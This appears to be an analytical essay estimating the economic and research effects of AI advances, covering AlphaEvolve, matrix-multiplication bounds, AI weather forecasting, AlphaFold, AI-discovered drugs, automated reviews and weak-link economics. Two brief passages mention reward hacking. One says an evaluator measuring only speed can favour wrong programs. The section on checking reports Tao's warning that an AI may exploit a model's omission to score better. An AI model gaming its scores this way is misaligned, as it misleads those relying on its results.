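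### How AlphaEvolve searches for savings

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms by rewriting their code. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, which may be slow, and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. Google's Gemini models read the code and propose changes. A small, fast model supplies many ideas and a larger one supplies better-considered ones.
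3. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the versions in a database and chooses promising ones to change or combine in the next round.
5. The cycle repeats, with the scores helping the models to write the next versions.

Unlike reinforcement learning, this loop changes the code, not the language model's parameters. Both methods depend on a good checker, though. If the evaluator measures only speed, the loop will favour fast programs even if they give wrong answers.

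The loop often finds nothing better than what people already have. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's system, reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A company's own code has usually had far less attention than a famous problem, so searches there may succeed more often, but the budget should allow for some that fail.

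### Working backwards from Google's figures

AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This figure already combines the three shares in the calculation, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply it by them again. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would gain $70 million worth of capacity from the same percentage. But Google describes the gain as more tasks completed on the same machines, which lowers the bill only if Google would otherwise have bought more machines.

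The second result concerns a kernel, a small program that does one heavily used calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A forecaster can use these two numbers to find the share of training time that the kernel took up:

1. A 1.23-fold speed-up saves 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, of the kernel's time.
2. That saving equals 1% of the whole training time.
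3. The kernel's original share was therefore 1% / 18.7%, or about 5.3%.

Under Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved no more than about 5% of the training time. Doubling the original kernel's speed would have been more than four times the actual speed-up, but it would have saved only about 2.7% of the training time, less than three times the actual saving.

The 5% is approximate because Google rounded its figures. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between about 3% and 8%. If "23%" means the kernel took 23% less time, the central estimate falls to 4.3%.

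Training is also only part of what an AI company pays for. If it made up 40% of the computing bill, cutting training costs by 1% would lower that bill by 0.4%. Google DeepMind reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, another kernel in many AI models. That figure is the best case, so a forecaster would need the average speed-up and the kernel's share of the work to estimate a saving.

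Automating kernel tuning also saves engineers' time. According to Google DeepMind, tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. For a kernel that runs only occasionally, this saving could be worth more than the speed-up.

### Sorting the results of the first year

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed results from many more fields. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some describe lower costs, some describe test results, and others describe better answers at an unknown cost.

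| Application | Reported change | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less data written to storage per request | Deployed saving |
| Google's AI chips | A more efficient circuit; no figure given | Deployed saving |
| FM Logistic, routing | 10.4% better routes, over 15,000 km less travel a year | Deployed saving |
| Klarna, model training | Training speed doubled for one large model | Deployed saving in computing time |
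| Power grids | Workable solutions found in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | Simulated gain |
| PacBio, DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Accuracy gain |
| WPP, advertising | 10% better accuracy | Accuracy gain |
| Natural-disaster prediction | 5% better accuracy overall | Accuracy gain |

Google is the source for describing the savings as "deployed", and even a deployed saving can be small. If the 10.4% at FM Logistic refers to distance, the old routes totalled about 144,000 km a year. The company would save about €15,000 a year at an assumed cost of €1 per kilometre, or about €75,000 at €5. A search that took an engineer several months could cost more than the first year's saving. The same percentage improvement over a hundred times the total distance would easily cover that cost.

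Doubling the training speed of one Klarna model halves its training time. If training that model accounted for 2% of Klarna's computing costs, the company would save 1% of those costs. Spanner's 20% also has to be scaled down, because writing to storage is only part of the cost of a database.

The power-grid result is less directly tied to electricity costs. The task is to choose how much each power station should generate so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. A neural network proposes a plan, which is workable if it respects all the limits. The share of unworkable plans fell from 86% to under 12%, so a grid operator using the network would need much less of the costly processing that repairs them. But a workable plan isn't necessarily cheaper, and Google DeepMind doesn't describe a grid that runs on the improved network.

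Greater accuracy has financial value only where mistakes cost money. For PacBio, a forecaster would estimate the savings by multiplying the number of errors avoided by the cost of finding or repeating each faulty result. Greater accuracy in an advertising model might be worth nothing if it never changes which advertisements a client buys.

When a process becomes cheaper, a company can also end up doing more work instead of spending less. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its software several-fold and now runs much larger simulations. A simulation of a given size costs Substrate less than before, but its total spending may not have fallen.

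All these figures come from Google and its customers. The 2026 announcement quotes staff at two customers, PacBio and the chemistry software maker Schrödinger, which reports a roughly fourfold speed-up. Neither company says how much money it saved. Outsiders can't easily check the 0.7% figure because they would need Google's private records. For a convincing check, an independent auditor would run the old and new versions on the same jobs and compare the total bills, including staff time and the cost of the search.

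Outsiders can check the mathematical results much more easily. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Anyone can expand the published formulas and see whether they give the right product, but this doesn't show how the method affects costs.

### Why a better exponent may save nothing

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, accounts for much of the computation in training and running AI models. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's kernel by finding better ways to split a large multiplication into smaller ones. Mathematicians study how quickly the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices get larger.

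The standard method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. For larger matrices, one can split each into a 2-by-2 grid of blocks, use his method on the blocks, and repeat it inside each block. The number of multiplications then grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices, and repeating it in the same way gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains.

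The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω (omega). Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of that improvement came from a new optimisation method, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's refinements to it. All else equal, this change in the exponent would reduce the number of operations by only about 0.2%, even for matrices with a million rows.

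In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the upper bound on ω to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it claimed that no method can do better, which would make ω exactly 9/4. The claimed minimum is half of *n* to the power 9/4, rounded up, and counts only multiplications and divisions. The table compares it with three known methods for multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the first two counts, and the others are calculated from the formulas.

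| Method or limit | Exponent | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Strassen's method | 2.807 | 282,475,249 |
| AlphaEvolve's method, repeated | 2.792 | 254,803,968 |
| OpenAI's claimed minimum | 2.25 | 2,965,821 |

Nobody knows a method that gets close to the claimed minimum at this size. A proof that no exponent below 2.25 is possible can save researchers from looking for one, but it doesn't make any existing program faster. It also leaves room for large savings, since the minimum here is about 95 times lower than Strassen's count. It applies only to exact calculation, whereas AI developers often save money by calculating less precisely.

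OpenAI's October result implies that methods with exponents close to 2.25 exist, but its proof didn't construct one. Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and called the result "galactic", meaning that it would be worth using only at absurdly large sizes. His method relies on multiplying polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2*z* + *z*². A basic step uses *c* multiplications to obtain *c* + 2 results, but the inputs have to be longer by a fraction 3/*c*. When *c* is 99, the step produces about 2% more results than it uses multiplications, but its inputs are about 3% longer. To turn such small gains into a useful reduction, the method repeats the step many times in many variables, so it is efficient only for enormous matrices.

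A method with a lower exponent can still need more operations in practice. Suppose a new method needs 1,000,000 × *n*^2.25 operations and the school method needs *n*³. The new method needs fewer only when *n*^0.75 is more than a million, so *n* must be more than 100 million. A single matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and, at two bytes each, would take up 20,000 terabytes. The factor of a million is invented. If it were only 1,000, the new method would need fewer operations once *n* passed 10,000.

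Even Strassen's much simpler method is often slower in practice than the usual method. For 16 × 16 matrices, one round of it takes 7,872 additions and multiplications instead of 7,936, a saving of less than 1%. According to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025), earlier versions on ordinary processors and graphics chips started to be faster than the usual method at matrix sizes ranging from about 900 to 20,000. Strassen's method has to store and fetch extra intermediate matrices, which takes time that a count of additions and multiplications leaves out.

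A forecaster should therefore use running times measured on the company's own chips, at the input sizes it uses. According to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the October results, nobody had yet found a case where the 9/4 method was faster in practice. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1% without a better exponent.

The evidence for OpenAI's two bounds also differs. Pass re-derived the upper bound with a more elementary proof. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) derives it for every field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also re-proves it and shows that the same ingredients can't give a lower exponent.

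The lower bound has had less outside checking. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, writes that OpenAI's Lean proof of the exponent ω covers methods that use division. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian report, says it covers only methods without division. Kasanmascheff reports that three proof checkers accepted the version without division. He also describes a September preprint in which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that ω is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result. In December, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* still described independent confirmation as pending. Whether Sun or OpenAI is right makes almost no difference to next year's computing bill.

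### Cheaper weather forecasts

AI reduced the cost of a central calculation in weather forecasting by a factor of hundreds or more. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water in each one, over many short time steps. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how conditions usually change over several hours, then applies this repeatedly to forecast the following days.

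The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made its AI model, AIFS, part of its official service in February 2025. ECMWF said that AIFS used about a thousandth of the energy its physics-based system needed for a forecast and performed up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Part of the energy saving comes from AIFS's less detailed grid. Its points were roughly 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, so AIFS had about one-eleventh as many points to calculate at each height.

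The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a new AI model. It said a 16-day forecast from the model took about 40 minutes and used 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart. NOAA built the model by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast on NOAA's own data, so Google had already paid part of the cost of developing the method.

Neither agency switched off its physics-based model when it introduced the new one. If NOAA runs both, it uses 100.3% as much computing as before instead of saving 99.7%. The third share in the calculation should therefore count only cases in which the new method replaces the old one.

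Running AI and physics-based models together can still be good value. Forecasters estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. NOAA said its AI ensemble used 9% of the computing of its physics-based one. It also combined the two, with 31 forecasts from each. The combined ensemble uses 109% of the computing of the physics-based one alone, whereas doubling the physics-based ensemble would use about 200%. Average computing per forecast falls by about 45%, although the total rises.

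The AI models were also worse at predicting some kinds of dangerous weather. NOAA reported that the first version of its model predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better at longer range but their intensity worse. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model still beat leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A model that learns from past weather has few or no examples of such extremes. Training that minimises the average error can also blur a storm, because a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place scores worse than a blurred one. A weather service that relied on the cheaper forecast could lose far more in one badly predicted disaster than it saved on electricity.

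Energy figures for both AI models may also leave out work that the models depend on. Before each forecast, the weather service combines millions of observations with a short physics-based forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. The AI models start from that estimate, and much of their training data came from applying the same process to past decades. Some newer systems, such as the University of Cambridge's Aardvark Weather, start directly from observations. They could avoid the estimation step before each forecast, but they still need the satellites, weather balloons and ground stations.

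Suppose a weather service spends 5% of its budget on running forecasts and the rest on observations, staff and other expenses. Replacing every physics-based run with an AI model that uses 0.3% of the computing would save 4.985% of the budget. Cutting the cost of running the AI model by 90% would save only another 0.0135%.

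## Estimating the effect on research

Research projects, like weather services, have parts that a breakthrough doesn't affect. To estimate the effect on a whole project, a forecaster can list its stages, from choosing a question to putting the answer to use, and note how long each stage takes, how many projects it can handle in a year, and what share of them get through it. The forecaster then changes only the figures that the AI affects and recalculates the total.

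### A drug, stage by stage

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 to find a promising compound and 8 to test it and get it approved. Suppose companies can put 100 compounds a year into trials, and 10 of them eventually reach patients. These are round numbers for illustration.

| Change | Years per drug | New drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 8.4 | 10 |
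| Discovery takes no time at all | 8 | 10 |
| Twice the share of compounds succeed | 12 | 20 |
| Discovery ten times faster and twice the share succeed | 8.4 | 20 |

Making drug discovery ten times faster cuts that stage from 4 years to 0.4 and the total from 12 years to 8.4, so the whole process becomes 1.43 times faster. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.5 times faster. A team that works on one drug at a time would finish 1.43 times as many in the same period. An industry limited by its trial places would get each drug 3.6 years sooner but no more drugs per year. Doubling the share of drugs that succeed doubles the output, provided the later and larger trials have room for the extra drugs that reach them.

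Mollick points out on One Useful Thing that doctors have to recruit, dose and monitor real patients for trials, and that the US Food and Drug Administration still requires people to review applications. Faster discovery could help indirectly by letting companies generate many more compounds and test only the best, but this works only if they can predict which compounds will succeed in people.

### AlphaFold made one step almost free

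Before AlphaFold, working out a protein's shape could take a laboratory months or years. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, held just under 200,000 in July 2022. That month, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded their free database to over 200 million predicted structures.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, according to Google DeepMind's 2025 account of the analysis. This increase, where one might have expected a drop, is likely due in part to predictions helping with the experiments themselves. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records how strongly a crystal scatters the beam in each direction but not the phase, the relative timing of the waves, which researchers need to calculate the shape. A good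 first guess at the shape can supply the missing phases. The laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may have been growing faster anyway, so AlphaFold probably did not cause the whole 40% increase.

Researchers outside structural biology have used the predictions too. *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (Deneke et al., 2024) used AlphaFold to look for sperm proteins that fit together. The model predicted that a little-studied protein, Tmem81, forms a complex with two others already known to matter for fertility. Experiments in zebrafish and mice then showed that males without Tmem81 are infertile or nearly so. The biologists were reusing a result from another field, and they still had to do the animal experiments.

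Researchers still need experimental protein structures alongside AlphaFold's predictions. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with experimental data and found that even very confident ones could be wrong about how parts of a protein are arranged. Drug designers need particularly fine detail. *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* (Karelina and colleagues, 2023) found that AlphaFold predicted the pockets where drugs bind much better than older modelling methods did. But using software to fit drugs into those pockets gave results no better than with the older models and much worse than with experimental structures.

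Even perfect structure prediction would remove only one step of drug discovery. If finding the structure took six months of the 12 years, getting it instantly would cut the total by about 4%, to 11.5 years. A laboratory that spends most of its time on structures would save a far larger share of its time.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Clinical trials are needed to find out whether AI raises the share of drugs that succeed. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for the first signs that a drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 were successful, or 88%, well above the usual rate of roughly 40 to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal.

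If the phase 1 success rate rose from 50% to 88% and nothing else changed, about 1.75 times as many drugs would reach patients. This assumes that the additional drugs that pass phase 1 do as well in later trials as the others. They may not, because a safe drug can still be ineffective. The phase 2 figure is also too uncertain to support strong conclusions. It is based on ten drugs, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

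The individual results up to the end of 2025 were mixed:

| Drug and developer | Disease | Trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) | Phase 2a, 71 patients | Acceptable safety and a possible improvement in lung function |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase 2a, 91 patients | Safe, but no better than placebo against itch and inflammation |
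| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2, 62 patients | Early signs of benefit faded, and Recursion dropped it |
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Phase 2b, 259 patients, then two phase 3 trials | Takeda reported success in both phase 3 trials |

Rentosertib is the clearest example of an AI-designed drug, because Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But the groups had only 18 and 17 patients, respectively. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between the groups at −11 to 248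 millilitres, so chance could explain it. Confirming the benefit would require a larger and longer trial.

Zasocitinib got furthest, but how much credit AI deserves is debatable because its discoverers relied heavily on Schrödinger's software, which combines machine learning with physics-based simulation. Recursion used AI to find a new use for a known molecule rather than to design one. Counting all these drugs as "AI-designed" mixes at least three different kinds of contribution, and any success rate for the group will depend on which kinds are included.

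### Twelve reviews in two days

Work that consists of reading and calculating doesn't have to wait for results from patients. One example is the Cochrane review, which combines the results of many medical studies to find out whether a treatment works. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) describes a system that reproduced and updated a whole issue of 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that Cao and colleagues estimated would normally take about 12 work-years. The system screened over 146,000 citations, read the full papers, extracted the data and ran the statistics. It did better than human reviewers at finding relevant studies and extracting data.

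Mollick reports that the system still couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, which human reviewers do routinely. He puts these cases at less than 1% of the errors, but someone still has to handle them.

At 230 working days a year, 12 work-years is 2,760 days, so finishing in two days is 1,380 times faster. If an expert then spends five days on each of the 12 reviews, chasing missing data and checking the conclusions, the total is 62 days and the speed-up falls to about 45 times, which would still transform the field. A faster model would then save at most two more days, whereas halving the expert's time would nearly double the speed.

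The reviews already existed, so people had already chosen the questions and decided which studies would count. Someone would have to make those decisions for a new review. Models also do much worse when they have to reproduce original research. R&D World, citing the Stanford survey, reports that the leading models beat human chemists on average on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, but score below 20% on a test of reproducing whole astrophysics papers.

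### Output, citations and a study that fell apart

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify research that used AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

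These figures don't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious scientists with large groups and plenty of money may be quicker to take up new tools, and they would have published more anyway. Fashionable methods also attract more citations. The study counts decades of older machine learning as AI, so its figures aren't an estimate of the effect of today's language models.

Random assignment would deal with the first problem, and for a while one study seemed to have used it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described an unnamed American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists at randomly chosen times. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more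 patents, and there were 17% more product prototypes. Two leading MIT economists praised the work, and the press reported it widely.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. A forecaster should give the paper's numbers no weight, even as a rough estimate, because the experiment may never have taken place.

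The paper was convincing partly because it had what other studies lacked, including a large sample, random timing and measurements from discovery to product. Its results also fitted what many readers expected. But the company was anonymous and the data were private, so outsiders couldn't check them. A sensible precaution is to remove each study from a forecast in turn and see how much the estimate changes. If the estimate depends on one unverified study, the forecaster should widen the range until somebody independent has seen the data.

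### Whether AI pulls research towards existing data

Hao and colleagues also found that AI use narrowed the range of topics scientists studied by almost 5% and reduced their engagement with each other's work by 22%. James Evans, one of the researchers, describes this as "closing off" fields, according to Mint. The researchers' explanation is that AI works best on topics with plentiful data, so scientists who use it concentrate on those topics.

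Other evidence supports this. In a Google survey of over 600 scientists, also reported by Mint, almost half said that AI pushes them towards safer projects with quick, publishable results. Only 28% thought it was helping them do more speculative work. Medical AI researchers have a similar problem, because exam questions are easier to obtain than patients' records. R&D World notes that in a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

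AlphaFold is a partial exception. It could not have been built without decades of public experimental structures, so the breakthrough came in a field that already had the data. But the Innovation Growth Lab found that new structures from AlphaFold's users were more likely to be unlike known ones. A tool built on old data can make unfamiliar areas easier to explore, at least when its predictions are accurate there.

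The narrowing is probably real but small so far, and AI may not be its only cause, because new data also attract researchers who don't use AI. To separate the effect of AI from that of new data, one could compare a field where a large dataset came out on a known date with a similar field that had none. If researchers who don't use AI moved towards the new data as fast as those who do, the data would explain the shift.

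### Solutions without understanding

Mathematics doesn't have to wait for clinical trials or slow experiments, so faster discovery should speed it up more than almost any other field. Many leading mathematicians think the speed is doing harm. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

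The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a measure of understanding, because nobody could do it without new ideas. Others would then discuss and simplify those ideas and eventually put them into textbooks. AI companies, they say, treat the solution as the goal because it shows how strong their models are, and rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. The medallists warn in their statement that without mathematicians willing to develop these ideas, they "would never become fully alive". Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, compares this approach to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*).

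In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) makes a more practical version of the complaint. Models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, so their proofs tend to be messy, poorly motivated and full of needless complications. Someone has to clean them up, and the community gives little credit for that work. Cohn contrasts Maryna Viazovska's solution to a problem Cohn had worked on for years, which opened up work for him and others, with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Even if Mochizuki's proof is correct, it has had little of the influence one would hope for, because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully.

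Terence Tao, one of the 25, had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In the slides for his 9 October lecture at Caltech, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he writes that mathematics developed under "proof scarcity", when solutions were rare and took great expertise. Counting solved problems was then a fairly accurate way to measure progress towards deeper goals. Now that proofs are becoming abundant, he argues, the count can rise without progress towards those goals, and pursuing a higher count blindly is actively harmful. He does not think mathematics is finished, since most problems at its frontier remain unsolved even with enormous amounts of computing.

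Some mathematicians welcome the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages that no one person can completely absorb. He also compares solving famous problems to finding longitude, a great scientific challenge that satellite receivers now handle routinely. Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, but his argument doesn't depend on who employs him.

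M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most but thinks they are blaming the wrong party. He writes that universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades, and that AI has merely become very efficient at producing them. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will stay bad at explaining. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that there is a crisis but rejects ranking understanding above solving problems. Some mathematicians want understanding to help them solve problems, while others solve problems to understand, and he doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong.

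The disagreement matters to a forecaster because it affects how much further research a solution leads to. If people can understand AI proofs quickly, they can build on each one; otherwise, hundreds of solved problems may lead to very little. The matrix multiplication result is encouraging because other mathematicians re-proved and extended it within about two months. But it is one of the best-known results among 372 families, and it attracted specialists who already knew the problem. Less famous results are a better test, and it is too early to count how many have led to further research.

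### Checking becomes the bottleneck

In March, Tao said in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* that people can suddenly generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem but then have to verify and evaluate them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had formalised in Lean 300 of the 719 main results in the October manuscripts, or about 42%, leaving 419 unformalised. If a referee needed two weeks for each of these, checking them would take about 18 work-years. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, objects to giving researchers the "unpaid labour" of checking proofs that may not have been written for people to read.

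Errors can also spread before anyone catches them. OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two depended on a construction from that manuscript.

Proofs are getting much easier to check. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but after years of work the referees still couldn't certify the whole proof. He turned to computer verification, and formalising the proof took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If that pace holds, the 419 remaining manuscripts may not need referees to check every line.

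They will still need people who can explain what the proofs mean. At a Stanford meeting in spring 2026, Tao proposed judging a proof by whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions" (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). He called simplifying a proof and connecting it to other results "proof digestion". Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the same meeting that people might outsource thinking within a few years, but not understanding.

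Companies can slow outside checking by keeping their methods private. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024. More than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Concern about such secrecy was one reason for the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, before the autumn dispute.

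Fields outside mathematics usually have no equivalent of Lean. In an October lecture reported in ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, Tao worried about people using AI to solve problems in power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design without understanding the models behind the answers. A solution can be flawless within a mathematical model and still fail in practice because the model left something out. An AI system may even exploit the omission to get a better score.

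Reviewers in other sciences also have more to read. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) estimated that scientists who began writing with language models posted about a third more papers in one large preprint collection and over 50% more in two others. Polished writing also stopped being a useful sign of quality, so editors lost a quick way to decide which papers deserved attention.

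Suppose a journal receives 90 papers a month and its referees can handle 100. If submissions rise by a third, to 120, the journal falls behind by 20 papers a month and has 240 waiting after a year. Helping scientists write faster would make the queue grow faster. If AI instead saved the referees a fifth of their time on each paper, they could handle 125 a month, and the queue would slowly shrink.

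## Estimating the effect on industries and jobs

Many industries have the same problem as the journal with too few referees. If AI becomes superhuman at one task but people still do the remaining tasks at their old pace, the industry's output may barely rise. Economists call this the weak-link argument, because a chain can hold no more than its weakest link can.

### The weak-link formula

The formula starts with a list of the tasks an industry needs and each task's share of the total cost. Every task begins with a productivity of 1, so a task that AI makes ten times as productive gets a 10. The effect on output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, an industry responds to a 10% fall in the relative price of one task by using only about 5% more of it relative to the rest. Output, as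 a multiple of its starting level, is then:

output = 1 / (sum of each task's initial cost share / its productivity)

Suppose AI raises productivity tenfold on tasks that make up 30% of costs. The cost of each unit of output falls to 0.7 + 0.3/10, or 0.73, of its original level, so the same spending produces 1/0.73, or about 1.37, times as much output. Even an unlimited gain on those tasks would raise output to only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times its original level. An unlimited gain on tasks that make up 2% of costs would raise output by about 2%.

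For any other elasticity σ except 1, with cost shares *s* and productivities *A*, the general formula is:

output = [sum of s × A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much the answer for the same 30% of costs depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a tenfold gain | Output after an unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 times | 1.13 times |
| 0.3 | 1.16 times | 1.17 times |
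| 0.5 | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 1 | 2.00 times | No limit |
| 2 | 2.72 times | No limit |

These figures assume that people and equipment stay at the tasks where they started. If all the people and equipment that AI frees could move to the other tasks without difficulty, the tenfold gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would multiply output by 1.58 instead of 1.37. The lower figure suits a forecast for next year, and the higher one a forecast that leaves time for retraining.

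### Weak links across the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the US economy since 1950. They first assume that every task is essential and that the elasticity between tasks is well below 1, using a value of 0.3. Most estimates of how easily machines can replace labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still.

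They also point to computers' share of US business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously. The automated tasks' share of income falls similarly in the formula's first example, from 30% to about 4%, because the tasks become so plentiful. The computer figures are good evidence of weak links for ordinary computers, but weaker evidence for AI, which may be able to take over tasks that ordinary computers couldn't.

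The second premise is that either a person or a machine can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore switches to the machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, if the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have.

The third premise is that machines improve faster, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors that Jones and Tonetti studied. They calculate that 87% of the growth in American businesses' productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if those businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950. Productivity here means output beyond what extra labour and capital explain.

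The historical figures are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic measurement". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, and defend this with Moravec's paradox, which Narayanan argues nobody has properly tested. But the argument about timing doesn't depend on the estimates or the assumption. A firm can adopt AI fully and see almost no gain in the first year.

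### O-ring automation and wages

A second version of the argument is about quality. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The idea of an O-ring economy comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which describes production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

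Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build a model of jobs on three premises:

1. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task lowers the value of all the others.
2. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks.
3. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better.

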